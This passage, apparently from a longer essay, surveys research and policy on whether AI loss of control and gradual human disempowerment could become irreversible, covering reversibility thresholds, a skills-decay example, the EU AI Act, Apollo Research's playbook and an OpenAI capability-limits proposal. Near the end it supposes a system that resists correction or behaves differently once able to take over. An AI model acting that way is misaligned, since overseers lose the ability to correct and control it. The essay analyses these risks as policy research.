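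As AI replaces human work and decisions, both kinds of influence weaken. The losses can reinforce each other, because people or companies that gain economic power can use it to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

They don't identify a date or a measurable threshold at which correction becomes impossible. They argue that it keeps getting harder, because people would have to correct the problem using the influence they are losing. For example, workers can win concessions by striking when their employer needs them, but the employer can ignore a strike if machines can do all the work.

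*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", up to which institutions can still find the resources to rebuild human expertise. Beyond it, rebuilding would require so much investment for so long, in competition with highly efficient AI systems, that no institution could rationally choose it. The paper does not specify where the threshold lies. The loss would then be prohibitively costly to reverse rather than strictly irreversible, and a cheaper way to train people might make rebuilding feasible again.

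Skills can become unrecoverable quite suddenly. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can run its power grid without AI, and it stops training new ones. Each year, 25 of them retire. If the country changes its mind, the remaining engineers agree to postpone retirement, and each can train five new engineers every five years, so the number of engineers multiplies by six every five years.

| Years since training stopped | Engineers left | Time needed to have 1,000 again |
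|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 5 years |
| 33 | 175 | 5 years |
| 35 | 125 | 10 years |
| 39 | 25 | 15 years |
| 40 | 0 | No recovery by this route |

For thirty-three years, one round of training would be enough, but seven years after that, nobody would be left to teach. New engineers might still learn from books or from the AI system itself, but if they learned from the system, the country would depend on the system it was trying to replace.

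*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Having little influence now therefore doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. This definition is close to Ord's idea of an unrecoverable outcome.

The process may also be hard to notice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as an accumulation of decisions to delegate, many of which make sense individually. A company can check whether it has delegated too much, but humanity as a whole has no central authority that could do this.

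### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people respond to what they think is happening and organise against changes they dislike. Their expectations alone can also have large effects. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could similarly cause major conflict before the technology does what people fear.

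Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland's argument that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The course of events could therefore branch or reverse. Jedlička makes the same objection to a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses irreversibly. That scenario also needs a reason why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

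The objection is strongest for the early stages, while employers still need workers and governments still need voters. It weakens later because resistance would rely on the influence that people were losing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* also warns that institutions could use official complaint channels to make further delegation look legitimate while changing little. Conflict could also lock in a bad result, for instance if a frightened government used AI to suppress its opponents.

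Nobody has observed the stage at which correction would fail. Kulveit and colleagues reason from present trends and incentives, while Jedlička relies on historical analogies and describes them as mainly heuristic. Together, their accounts support acting early, because in both, people have more power to change course now than they might have later.

### How laws and research bodies grade reversibility

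The European Union's AI Act uses a much less demanding standard. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses of AI to the Act's high-risk list. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available. Article 7 does not count outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

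An outcome can therefore fail the test even if it is far from strictly irreversible. It might be expensive to undo, take years to put right or be only partly restorable. An injury that heals in a month fails automatically, because it harms someone's health. The rule is a crude measure of reversibility, but under it officials can regulate the cause of an injury without first proving that the injury is permanent. Applying it also doesn't require forecasts about superintelligence, since ordinary software can already harm people in these ways.

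The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter standard for the most serious cases. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This would include strictly irreversible loss of control, but also loss that people could reverse by a method nobody had yet thought of. The report treats such scenarios as possibilities for future systems, and experts disagree about how likely they are.

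The *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, grades loss of control by severity and persistence. From mildest to worst, the grades are "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. Measuring severity and persistence separately is sensible, because a brief failure at a power station could kill people, while a chatbot fault could last for years without doing harm. The case for preparing for the worst grades rests on a literature review and possible pathways, not on cases that have already happened. The playbook recommends restricting where people use a system, what tools it has and what it has permission to do, so that less depends on regaining control afterwards.

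### Requiring safeguards before each step

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, rather than rely on later correction. The limits would change over time.

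Altman and Brockman's proposal makes sense if people might be unable to regain control, or could regain it only at enormous cost, so they don't have to show that a failure would be strictly irreversible. The proposal resembles the containment-first approach that regulators took to recombinant DNA. Developers can also hold a system back by training it to stay close to an earlier version or by stopping its training early, as Marklund and colleagues mention.

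The dispute about a single attempt still applies to this proposal, because a company would have to judge its safeguards by testing systems that hadn't yet passed the limit, and those tests might not predict what happened afterwards. Small steps between limits would help if lessons from one level usually carried over to the next, as Christiano and Collier expect, but much less if a system behaved differently once it could take over.

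The companies would also need to know when they had reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that this measure leaves out much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it. If he is right, a system could become able to resist correction while its score was still below the agreed limit.
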